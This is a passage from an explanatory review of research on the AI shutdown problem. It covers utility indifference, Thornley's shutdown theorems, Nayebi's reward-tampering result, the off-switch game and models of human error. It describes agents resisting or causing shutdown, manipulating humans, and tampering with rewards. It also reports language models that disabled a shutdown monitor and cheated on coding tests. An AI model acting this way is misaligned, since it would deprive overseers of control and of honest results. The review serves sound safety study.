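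Utility indifference guarantees much less. Carey and Everitt could show only that the agent obeys in situations that actually arise, and even then they had to assume that its earlier actions always leave it able to obey. That assumption excludes the heavy machinery example. They also had to assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant.

Causal indifference, a variant Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does better. The agent scores each plan twice, once as if someone had forced the button to be pressed and once as if someone had forced it to stay unpressed, and adds the scores. Software that ignores the button now gains 0.01 in one case and loses 1,000 in the other, so the agent writes the obedient version. The agent also gains nothing from the coin-toss arm, because forcing the button to stay unpressed does not make the coin land heads. Arbital's article warns that such an agent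 may still misjudge the real world, where button presses are correlated with other events.

Carey and Everitt found a case where both kinds of indifference fail. A human wants the agent to shut down half the time and would normally ask it to, but the agent can manipulate the human, who may then fail to ask. Both indifferent agents manipulate the human because doing so increases their own reward. The human ends up with an expected utility of −1/4, when shutting down would have given 0. Indifference removes the incentive to manipulate people in order to prevent a button press, but an agent may still have other reasons to manipulate them, and this can prevent the press as a side effect.

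They also describe an algorithm that would impose their three conditions directly. However, two of those conditions, vigilance and caution, are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have much less need for an off switch.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking one. The agent cares only about the immediate reward for each action, which equals the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts. In the earlier example, the agent would earn 10 plus the bonus by carrying on while accepting shutdown, more than it would from any other option. It would gain nothing by building the coin-toss arm, because refusing to shut down does not change how the coin lands.

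Hudson extends the method to successors by penalising any action that creates an agent without the same property, but this assumes that designers can list those actions. Hudson also tested the idea by describing such a goal in the instructions of three language models. The models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they were told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the modified goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. Hudson acknowledges that an agent with such a goal could still prevent its shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else, as happens in Carey and Everitt's example.

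## Why do the shutdown theorems say that useful agents will interfere with the button?

Soares and colleagues' proofs about a fixed reward for shutdown cover only agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's three theorems assume less. The First Theorem connects an agent's preferences about whether the button is pressed to whether it interferes with the button. The Second implies that a useful agent will often have such preferences, and the Third concerns how much it will give up to act on them.

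An agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted it to. Thornley does not count on anyone building one, because human preferences are complex and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. So he asks what would keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button even if its goals were wrong.

### Trajectories, lotteries and the button

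In Thornley's model, the world is in some state at each time step, and the agent chooses an action. A trajectory is a full sequence of these states and actions. The agent is usually unsure which trajectory an action will lead to, so each action gives it a lottery, a set of possible trajectories with a probability for each. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong. The model contains no reward function because it describes an agent whose training is over.

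The agent has preferences between lotteries. If it prefers one available action to another, it never chooses the worse one. If it has no preference between them, because it is indifferent or has a preferential gap, the model does not determine which it chooses.

The First Theorem applies in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent has three options.

| Action | Chance of a press | Example |
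|---|---|---|
| Prevent: try to stop people pressing the button | f | 0.1 |
| Leave: do nothing to the button | g | 0.5 |
| Cause: try to bring about a press | h | 0.9 |

The theorem requires only that f < g < h. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and keeps running otherwise. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, so interference takes no time or energy.

### The First Theorem

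The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses these predictions to work out what each action would give it now.
3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them. It may still care whether anyone presses the button.
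4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between two prospects makes no difference to the agent if it is indifferent between them.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

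Let P be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and U the lottery it expects if nobody does. The theorem states that an agent that meets all six conditions will choose Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U. The proof runs as follows:

1. There are three versions of P, one for each action the agent might have taken beforehand, and they differ only in that action. The agent doesn't care about the difference, so it is indifferent between the three versions. The same is true of U. By Transitivity, an agent that prefers U to P in one version does so in all of them.
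2. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a 90% chance of U and a 10% chance of P. Leave gives it a 50% chance of each, and Cause gives it a 10% chance of U and a 90% chance of P.
3. If the agent prefers U to P, then by Better Chances it prefers a 90% chance of U to a 50% or 10% chance, so it chooses Prevent. If it prefers P to U, the same reasoning leads it to choose Cause.

Option Set Independence is needed throughout, because the proof compares lotteries two at a time without mentioning the agent's other options.

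The agent loses nothing by interfering, so even the slightest preference about whether the button is pressed is enough to make it interfere. The fixed reward for shutdown had the same problem when the loss from interfering was close to zero.

The First Theorem does not assume complete preferences, so an agent that satisfies its conditions may have no preference between U and P. In that case it also has no preference between the three actions, and so has no reason to interfere or to choose Leave. The theorem also describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down, and Thorstad's reply depends on this.

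### The Second Theorem

An agent could escape the First Theorem by having no preferences about the press. The Second Theorem makes this look difficult for a useful agent. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and complete preferences, and states that if an agent has no preference between X and Y, anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

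If an agent with complete preferences lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent between them. So if it prefers some third option to X, then by Transitivity it also prefers that option to Y.

Thornley illustrates the consequences with an agent trained to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and in either case the agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts. When two trajectories are equally long, it prefers the one with more facts. An agent without such preferences could not be relied on to do its job.

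Six short trajectories and six long ones make 36 pairs. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 5. Since it prefers a short trajectory with 4 facts to the short one with 3, it must also prefer the one with 4 to the long one. By the same reasoning, it must prefer the long one to a short one with 2 facts. For each long trajectory, there can therefore be at most one short trajectory where the agent has no preference between the two, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In each of the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short trajectory or the long one.

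An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches this limit. It is indifferent in the 6 pairs where the numbers are equal, and it prefers the short trajectory in 15 pairs and the long one in the other 15.

Some of these pairs could never be the two possible outcomes of a single choice. If the agent has already found 3 facts when it gets a chance to interfere, it cannot end up with a long trajectory that contains only 2. A press would leave it with a short trajectory of 3 facts, while carrying on could lead to a long one with 3, 4 or 5. But the agent can still lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of those three long ones.

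Thornley admits that the example is "unduly precise", since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts to fewer. Any conclusion about how often an agent will care about its button depends on both the theorem and the claim that a useful agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length. The more such preferences it has, the fewer pairs of trajectories of different lengths it can leave unranked.

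Without completeness, the proof fails at its first step. The agent could have a preferential gap between the short and long trajectories in all 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer within each length. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences of this kind.

### The Third Theorem

In practice, interfering with the button usually has a downside for the agent. An agent that guards its button, for example, has less time to discover facts. The Third Theorem gives reasons to doubt that this downside will be enough to deter it.

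Thornley now scores how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, for example by the number of facts it finds. A trajectory becomes a list of these scores, and the list ends in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, complete preferences and Pareto Indifference. Pareto Indifference means that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same score at every step and the same time of shutdown.

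The theorem applies to agents with some patience, which means that they will accept less now in return for enough later. For example, take an agent that would normally find 10 facts in step 1 and 10 in step 2, written (10, 10). Suppose it is patient in two ways:

- It would give up 4 facts in step 1 to gain 5 in step 2, so it prefers (6, 15) to (10, 10).
- It would not take 4 extra facts in step 1 at the cost of 5 in step 2, so it prefers (10, 10) to (14, 5).

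All three cases are the same after step 2. In a fourth case, (10, shutdown), someone presses the button at step 2. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it must either prefer one of (10, 10) and (10, shutdown) to the other or be indifferent between them.

| The agent's view of (10, 10) and (10, shutdown) | What follows | What the agent will give up |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers (10, 10) | It prefers (6, 15) to (10, shutdown) | 4 early facts to prevent a press |
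| Prefers (10, shutdown) | It prefers (10, shutdown) to (14, 5) | 4 early facts to cause a press |
| Indifferent | Both of the above | 4 early facts to prevent a press in one case, and to cause one in the other |

Even an agent that is exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on as normal will make sacrifices to control the button. It will make them to prevent shutdown when carrying on offers slightly more than usual, and to cause shutdown when carrying on offers slightly less.

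The table does not establish that the agent would give up 4 facts only to avoid shutdown, preferring (6, 10) to (10, shutdown), because the agent that gives them up also finds 15 facts in step 2 instead of 10. The agent would have that preference if it also preferred (10, 5) to (10, shutdown) and were just as patient in that case, since it would then prefer (6, 10) to (10, 5). The theorem also covers preferences between trajectories rather than actions, so the agent will interfere only if some available action leads to the trajectory it prefers. Thornley accordingly writes that the result "suggests" the agent would be willing to spend resources on controlling the button.

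Thornley's own example involves a larger sacrifice. The agent would rather find 101 facts in step 2 than 50 in step 1, which requires little patience, so it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown). Thornley also supposes that the agent doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it finds nothing, so it considers (50, 0, shutdown) exactly as good as (50, shutdown). It therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown), which means it would give up all 50 facts it could have found in step 1 to delay shutdown by one step.

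### Patience against shutdownability

The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Suppose an agent can gain 5 facts in step 2 by giving up some in step 1. It will give up to 2 if it demands 2.5 later facts for each early one, and up to 4 if it demands only 1.25. An agent that valued early and late facts equally would give up any number below 5. The theorem implies that an agent willing to make any of these trades would also make a corresponding sacrifice to prevent or cause a press.

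Designers could make an agent impatient by rewarding it more in training for discovering facts sooner. But an agent with no patience at all would consider only the next step, which may be very short because each action begins a new step. Thornley expects such an agent to appear to be "flailing wildly". With a moderately patient agent, people would have to ensure that interfering always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to. Holtman's car factory agent needs a similar safeguard.

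### A checklist of conditions to violate

The three theorems rely on different sets of conditions.

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backward Induction | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Yes | No | No |
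| Better Chances | Yes | No | No |
| Complete preferences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto Indifference | No | No | Yes |
| Patience | No | No | Yes |

Thornley treats the conditions as a checklist for designers, who must make sure their agent violates at least one of them. For each condition, he asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. After what he calls a cursory examination, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

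- An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, so it is hard to see how it could be useful.
- Better Chances seems necessary for even minimally sensible decisions under uncertainty.
- Designers might be able to train useful agents that violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, but Thornley does not see how this would stop them from interfering.
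- Training an agent to dislike manipulating its button is a natural idea, but he doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough.
- Impatience makes interference less attractive, but also makes the agent less useful.

Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence. It adjusts the value of shutdown to match what the agent could otherwise have achieved, so whether the agent prefers shutdown to some third outcome depends on its other options. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but he cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found in it. He was already exploring incomplete preferences when he published the theorems.

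The checklist shows designers where to look for an answer, and an easy one may exist even though none has been found. Thornley proves his theorems, but his judgements about what designers could train are informal, and he presents them as provisional.

### Agents that maximise a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reaches a similarly negative verdict from different assumptions. Nayebi's agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less. It may be unable to observe everything about its situation, and its environment has three special features:

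1. The agent can switch itself off, after which it receives a reward of 0 forever.
2. It can tamper with its reward, so that from then on it receives a constant amount more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
3. Some states are catastrophic for humans, but the agent's reward for being in them is positive.

No single reward function can satisfy all five of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent across every environment of this kind (Proposition 1). The proof relies on three incentives. First, the agent will not switch itself off if it expects any positive reward from continuing. Second, it will tamper with its reward whenever it can. If genuine rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, they total at most 10, while tampering to get a constant reward of 2.1 yields 21. Third, if the only route to a very large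 reward passes through a catastrophe, the agent will take that route. In the proof this reward is half as large as the one from tampering, so the third incentive would matter only where the agent could not tamper.

Nayebi extends the result to environments where what happens next can depend on the whole history. This works because the argument uses only the rewards that follow switching off or tampering.

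Nayebi assumes much more than Thornley about both the agent and its surroundings, including a numerical reward and an opportunity to tamper with it. Thornley's first two theorems don't need a numerical reward, and none of Thornley's three theorems needs an opportunity to tamper. Nayebi's agent also counts reward it gets by tampering as a real gain, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would resist a change to its goal.

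Proposition 1 also involves no human or button. Shutdown is an action the agent can take, and the proof shows when the agent won't take it. Thornley's First Theorem deals more directly with interference, because his agent must decide whether to change the chance that someone else presses the button.

To avoid the problem, Nayebi gives the agent five utilities instead of one reward. In order of priority, they reward it for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights chosen so that the task can never outweigh deference. Because this sum is a single number, the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley's First Theorem does not apply to the agent because it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. A trajectory in which it interferes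 with the switch scores lower than an otherwise identical one in which it does not.

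## Do these results contradict one another?

The results do not contradict one another, because each holds only for agents and situations that meet its assumptions. In Neth's hotel example, we can move from one model to the next by changing one assumption at a time, and each change alters the robot's best choice.

### One hotel in three models

In Neth's first case, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, or 10 on average. It can book at once or ask her first. In all three versions, Rob has a 40% chance of receiving a refusal if it asks.

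In the off-switch game, Alice refuses exactly when the hotel would be bad for her, so the bookings she allows are worth 30 on average. Rob asks because asking is worth 18, while booking at once is worth 10.

Now suppose that a faulty phone sends Rob a refusal 40% of the time, whatever the hotel is like. Rob has the same goal and the same beliefs about the hotel, but an approval no longer means the hotel is good. A booking is worth 10 on average, with or without approval, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Rob therefore books without asking, and would also disable an off switch that worked like this phone. Rob is still acting for Alice, because random refusals would lose her more by blocking good hotels than they would save her by blocking bad ones.

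The third version adds the correction from utility indifference. Refusals are still random, but the designers credit Rob with 10 whenever it has to stop, which is what it expects from a booking that goes ahead. Asking is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, the same as booking at once. Rob would therefore book without asking if asking lowered its utility by even 0.01, and would ask if avoiding the question lowered it by that much.

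In every version, the advantage of asking over booking at once is

P(refusal) × (value of stopping − expected value of the booking, given a refusal)

| Version | Value of stopping | Value of the booking, given a refusal | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals track Alice's interests | 0 | −20 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Refusals are random | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × (−10) = −4 |
| Refusals are random, with a correction | 10 | 10 | 0 |

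Rob gains by leaving Alice in control only if her refusal would make stopping look better to him than going on. In the off-switch game, it does so because her refusal is evidence that the hotel is worse than Rob thought. Utility indifference instead raises the value of stopping, by just enough to equal the value of going on.

The two methods do not combine well. Soares and colleagues set the correction so that the agent values each action at the utility it expects if nobody presses the button. If Alice's refusals match her interests, a corrected Rob values asking at 30, although Alice gains only 18 on average. If she were fussier and approved only hotels worth more than 50 to her, Rob would value asking at 55, while her average gain would fall to 0.1 × 55 = 5.5. Rob would therefore have a reason to make her fussier. The same fault leads an indifferent agent to build an arm that presses its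 button after an unlucky coin toss.

### A press that carries no information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves make the comparison with a random press by replacing the human with a chance event. The value of deferring is then a weighted average of the action's value and zero, which is never greater than the larger of the two. Deferring therefore cannot be the robot's single best option. At best, it ties with another option, for example when a good action is certain to go ahead.

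They call this "analogous to the indifference results" of Soares and colleagues. The analogy is loose, because a robot facing a random press is indifferent only in special cases, whereas the correction is designed to produce indifference every time. But the comparison shows that uncertainty about human values is not enough to make a robot defer, since the robot facing a random press is just as uncertain as before.

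Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also split the robot's incentive to defer into two parts. One is the loss it would expect if the press were a random event such as lightning. The other is the gain from the link between the human's decision and the value of the action. They derive the split for normally distributed beliefs, but a more general version covers the hotel:

E[πU] = E[π] × E[U] + Cov(π, U)

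Here π is the probability that Alice allows the booking, U is its value, and the covariance, Cov, measures how closely her approval follows that value. For the hotel, 18 = 0.6 × 10 + 12. The information in Alice's decision adds 12, and random refusals at the same rate would reduce the expected value by 4, leaving the advantage of 8. If her decision tracked her interests only a third of the time and was otherwise random, the information would add only 4, which would just offset the loss from refusals, and Rob would be indifferent.

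This also helps to explain why Soares and colleagues rejected uncertainty as a solution before the off-switch game appeared. They imagined an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Their objection is little evidence that the drugs are failing to produce satisfaction, which is the only thing the agent maximises. The example does not conflict with the theorem about deference, in which a press of the off switch is evidence about the quantity that the robot maximises.

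### Why the First Theorem does not cover Rob

Thornley's First Theorem appears to conflict directly with the off-switch game. Rob maximises expected utility, so its preferences are complete, and it can also satisfy all six of the theorem's conditions. It prefers an approved booking, worth 30, to stopping, worth 0. The theorem therefore seems to imply that Rob will prevent Alice from stopping it, yet in the game Rob asks her.

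Thornley's paper does not discuss this case, so the likely explanation is inferred from his definitions. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's action changes only the chance that the button is pressed. Once the agent knows whether the button was pressed, it must therefore have the same expectations about the future whichever action it took.

Rob's options match Thornley's three actions. Booking at once is Prevent, asking is Leave, and switching itself off is Cause.

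| Rob's action | Chance of a stop | Value of an unstopped booking, random refusals | Value of an unstopped booking, informative refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once (Prevent) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask (Leave) | 0.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Switch itself off (Cause) | 1 | none | none |

With random refusals, an unstopped booking is worth 10 whether or not Rob asked. This fits the definition, and the theorem correctly predicts that Rob will interfere. With informative refusals, an unstopped booking is worth 30 if Rob asked, because Alice must have approved it, but only 10 if he did not. Interfering therefore changes the value of an unstopped booking as well as the chance of a press, so the theorem does not apply. Its proof would fail at the first step, where Thornley establishes that the agent is indifferent between the unpressed lotteries that follow its three actions.

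This depends partly on what counts as a trajectory. If a trajectory includes how much Alice enjoys her stay, the explanation holds. If it includes only outward events such as the booking, the two unstopped trajectories differ only in whether Rob asked, and the situation may fit the definition. But then Rob prefers the trajectory in which it asked, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Either way, at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

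Thornley later relaxes the assumption that interference changes only the chance that the button is pressed, but just to allow for the time, energy and other resources that interfering takes. He does not consider the information an agent loses by interfering. Because of that loss, Rob has no reason to take the decision away from Alice, even though it has complete preferences and cares whether she stops it, as the Second Theorem would lead us to expect of a useful agent.

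An agent with the wrong goal may not become more willing to ask Alice just because her decisions are informative. Suppose Rob maximises its commission, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and Alice refuses the 40% of hotels that pay the most commission because they overcharge her. Rob would have earned an average of 16 on each refused booking, so asking costs it 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 on average, compared with 4 if she refused 40% at random. Rob therefore has more reason to avoid asking when Alice's decisions are informative. Thornley's theorems are meant for agents whose goals may be wrong in this way.

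*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches a related conclusion by treating the shutdown problem as an assistance game. Each option combines a task with either shutting down or staying on, and the human tells the robot whether to shut down or stay on. The paper assumes that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task are independent, so an option's utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. It then proves that a robot can avoid both blocking a shutdown people want and causing one they don't want, whatever the task, only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction, with the choice the human asked for scoring higher.

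A robot could fail to learn this from data about people's choices if the data did not record the instructions. It would instead learn a fixed preference for whichever outcome people chose more often. It would then try to prevent or cause shutdown regardless of what the human had said, much as Thornley's theorem predicts.

### Does asking the agent to shut down change the result?

Thorstad makes a different case against using the First Theorem to show that shutdown is hard. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when he asks. Its preference after the request differs from its preference before. He argues that the First Theorem describes only preferences before a request, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down.

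He therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. The request could make a difference in two ways:

- **It changes the agent's beliefs.** A request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are. Many agents would then prefer to shut down. Thorstad describes this as the lesson of assistance games.
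- **It changes what the agent's actions mean.** Preventing a press now defies a request. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between defying the request and complying with it, so it would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

The first argument does not refute the theorem. If a request makes the agent prefer shutdown, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the theorem implies that the agent will try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thorstad can accept this because his version of the shutdown problem allows an agent to cause its own shutdown. Under Thornley's definition, this is still a failure, though one of little concern if somebody has just asked the agent to shut down.

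The obvious reply to both arguments is that they require the agent to care about what people want, and that the first also requires it to trust the request. In the hotel example, a refusal from Alice lowers Rob's estimate of the booking's value from 10 to −20, so Rob prefers to stop. Her refusal would not change Rob's mind if Rob cared only about earning a fixed commission of 10, or if Rob cared about Alice but thought her refusals were random. The same conditions determine whether Rob asks Alice in the first place.

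Thorstad's model also omits a requirement from his own version of the problem, that the agent not try to prevent shutdown requests. In the model, the agent acts only after the human has had the chance to make a request, so it cannot prevent one. The off-switch game covers this earlier stage, but only for a robot that already has a reason to listen to the human.

Thorstad anticipates the reply that agents might be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them. He responds that anyone who relies on this assumption must state it precisely and defend it. He adds that an agent could often fail to do what people want and still not cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

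In a paper published two years earlier, Thornley raised doubts about training an agent to dislike manipulating its button, and those doubts suggest an answer. An agent trained not to block people's access to the button could still persuade them not to press it, enlist other agents to block it, or build a decoy. Training against each method might produce separate aversions instead of a general one, and even a general aversion might fail if the agent found an unprecedented opportunity to achieve its goal. The same doubts could apply to a trained tendency to respect human requests.

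Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to resist shutdown and cause catastrophes, which is what the argument was supposed to show. He is right that the First Theorem does not show this, since it takes the agent's preferences as given. But he does not show that trained agents will care enough about human requests, or keep caring in situations unlike those in training. Thornley wants assurance that an agent will leave its button alone, and Thorstad wants evidence that it would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but the theorem can provide neither unless we know what preferences training produces.

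### Different standards of success

The models also differ in what they count as good behaviour. Carey and Everitt distinguish an agent that follows people's properly informed shutdown instructions from one that is "shutdown aligned", meaning it shuts down whenever this would be better for the human. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instructions, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever it should, but the user does not control it. If the user came to care about being obeyed instead, the chatbot would leave the user worse off than if it had shut down.

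An agent in an assistance game aims to produce the best outcome for the human, so it is closer to this second standard. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned if it knows the human's values and what the human has observed, controls its own shutdown, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request. An agent that meets these conditions does not need to learn from the request.

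The two standards are closer when the agent is uncertain whether shutdown is needed. Carey and Everitt consider a shutdown-aligned agent that controls its own shutdown, does not always shut down, and can be shut down without doing harm on average. They prove that if this agent can never rule out that shutdown is necessary when someone requests it or supervision lapses, it will obey the requests it actually receives and ensure that the human still requests shutdown when needed. These conditions are demanding, but when they hold, an agent that cares only about outcomes can end up following instructions.

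| Result | What the agent values | Must its preferences be complete? | What a press or request tells it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game, rational human | The human's utility, about which it is uncertain | Yes | The action would be harmful | It defers |
| Off-switch game, random press | The same | Yes | Nothing about the action | It gains nothing by deferring, and usually loses |
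| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | A fixed goal, plus a correction after a press | Yes | Possibly something, but the correction equalises the averages | It obeys, but will not pay to keep the button working and may arrange presses after bad luck |
| First Theorem (Thornley) | Any goal that gives it a preference about the press | No | Nothing that depends on whether it interfered | It prevents or causes a press |
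| Second and Third Theorems (Thornley) | A goal that requires fine distinctions and some patience | Yes | The theorems do not model this | It often cares about the press and will make sacrifices over it |
| Shutdown after a request (Thorstad) | Human preferences, among other things | No | Carrying on may be catastrophic | It accepts shutdown or seeks it |

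## What happens to deference when humans make mistakes or lack information?

Rob asks Alice about the hotel because he can infer from a refusal that the booking would be bad for her. A refusal would be weaker evidence of this if she sometimes turned down hotels she would have enjoyed, or if Rob knew something about the hotel that she did not. Later models relax these assumptions one at a time. In these models, the robot still works only for the human, but it sometimes does better by acting without asking.

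### The noisily rational human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with its driving.

They model mistakes with a "noisily rational" human, who allows an action worth U with probability

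π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

β measures how error-prone the human is. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her decisions approach a coin toss. She errs most often when little is at stake. If β is 10, Alice approves a hotel worth −10 to her about 27% of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2% of the time.

Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to defer when its beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

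Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- **Pr(C)** is the probability of a correction, meaning that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, she does this by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, she does it by letting the action go ahead.
- **|μ|** is the distance of the robot's best guess from zero. Multiplied by Pr(C), it gives the expected loss from random corrections.
- **π′** is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to allow an action that is slightly better. E[π′] averages this slope over the robot's beliefs. It is small if she decides almost at random, and also if she nearly always gives the same answer.
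- **σ²** measures the robot's uncertainty. The more uncertain the robot is, the more it gains from a human whose decisions follow the value of the action.

Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 30, which is close to the first hotel example. If Alice is perfectly rational, the first term is about 11.3 and the second is 10 × 0.37 = 3.7, so Δ is about 7.6. If she decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and she overrides Rob half the time, so Δ is −5.

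Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found that in the cases in between, deferring to this kind of human is at least as good as the robot's other options exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). In the example, Rob defers as long as β is no more than 45. At 45, Alice would approve a hotel worth −20 to her 39% of the time, so Rob defers even when her judgement is very poor. But if μ were 40 and σ were 10, Rob would defer only if β were no more than 1.25, so Alice would have to approve hotels worth −5 less than 2% of the time. The car with the toddler is like the second case, because the robot is confident, and the human's β is high.

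### Mistakes of any kind

People do not always make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and colleagues allow the human any pattern of mistakes and the robot any beliefs. Because game theory normally assumes rational players, they represent a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Chance determines first how much the action is worth to the human, and then whether she will choose the better or the worse option for her. The robot observes neither outcome. With only two options, a mistake always means picking the worse one, so this representation covers every possible mistake.

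The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one. It follows that the gain from asking rather than acting is

P(bad) × P(she refuses, given bad) × average harm − P(good) × P(she refuses, given good) × average benefit

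The value of asking the human first is the harm she prevents minus the benefit she blocks by mistake. Mistaken approvals can reduce the harm she prevents to zero, but they cannot by themselves make the value negative, because a robot that receives one does only what it would have done without asking. So a robot that expects its action to be good has reason to avoid asking only if it expects she might refuse by mistake.

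### How rare must misleading signals be?

Neth applies the same reasoning to a confident robot. In the second hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 and is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically.

If Alice wants the hotel, Rob gets the average benefit of 45 only when she answers correctly. If she does not, Rob causes the average harm of 5 when she answers wrongly. Asking is therefore worth

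0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. The limit depends heavily on Rob's confidence.

| Rob's belief about the booking | Book without asking | Ask first | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |
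| Between −1 and 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01ε | 0.01% |

However small the error rate, Neth observes, some degree of confidence will make Rob stop asking.

These limits assume that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. If she were instead noisily rational, with β = 5 in the second case, she would answer wrongly about 6% of the time, five times Neth's limit, but nearly all her mistakes would concern hotels that made little difference to her. Asking her would be worth about 40.2, so Rob would still ask. Neth's calculation shows that a low error rate does not guarantee deference, but an AI could still defer to people who are wrong more often if they err mainly on trivial matters.

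The example also shows that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. If ε is 2%, a refusal from Alice lowers Rob's estimate of the booking's value from 40 to about 2.8. The estimate stays above zero because Rob considers it fairly likely that she wants the hotel and gave the wrong answer. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book in either case, for an expected value of 40. Deferring is worth slightly less, about 39.7, because Rob has to obey a refusal even when it still expects the booking to be worthwhile.

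### Does the robot value learning?

Neth's other argument is that a robot might not even want to listen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good's theorem states that an agent choosing among a set of actions never expects to do worse by first learning something at no cost:

Σ P(E) × (highest expected utility, given E) ≥ highest expected utility without learning

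The sum covers every piece of evidence E the agent might receive. Whatever it learns, the agent can still choose the action it would have chosen without the evidence, so it will change its choice only if it expects to gain. This argument requires at least three conditions, and Neth gives reasons to think each could fail.

- **The agent maximises expected utility.** Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when it lacks the information for exact ones. Such agents sometimes prefer to avoid free information. A cautious agent, for example, may give so much weight to the risk of misleading evidence that it would rather not look.
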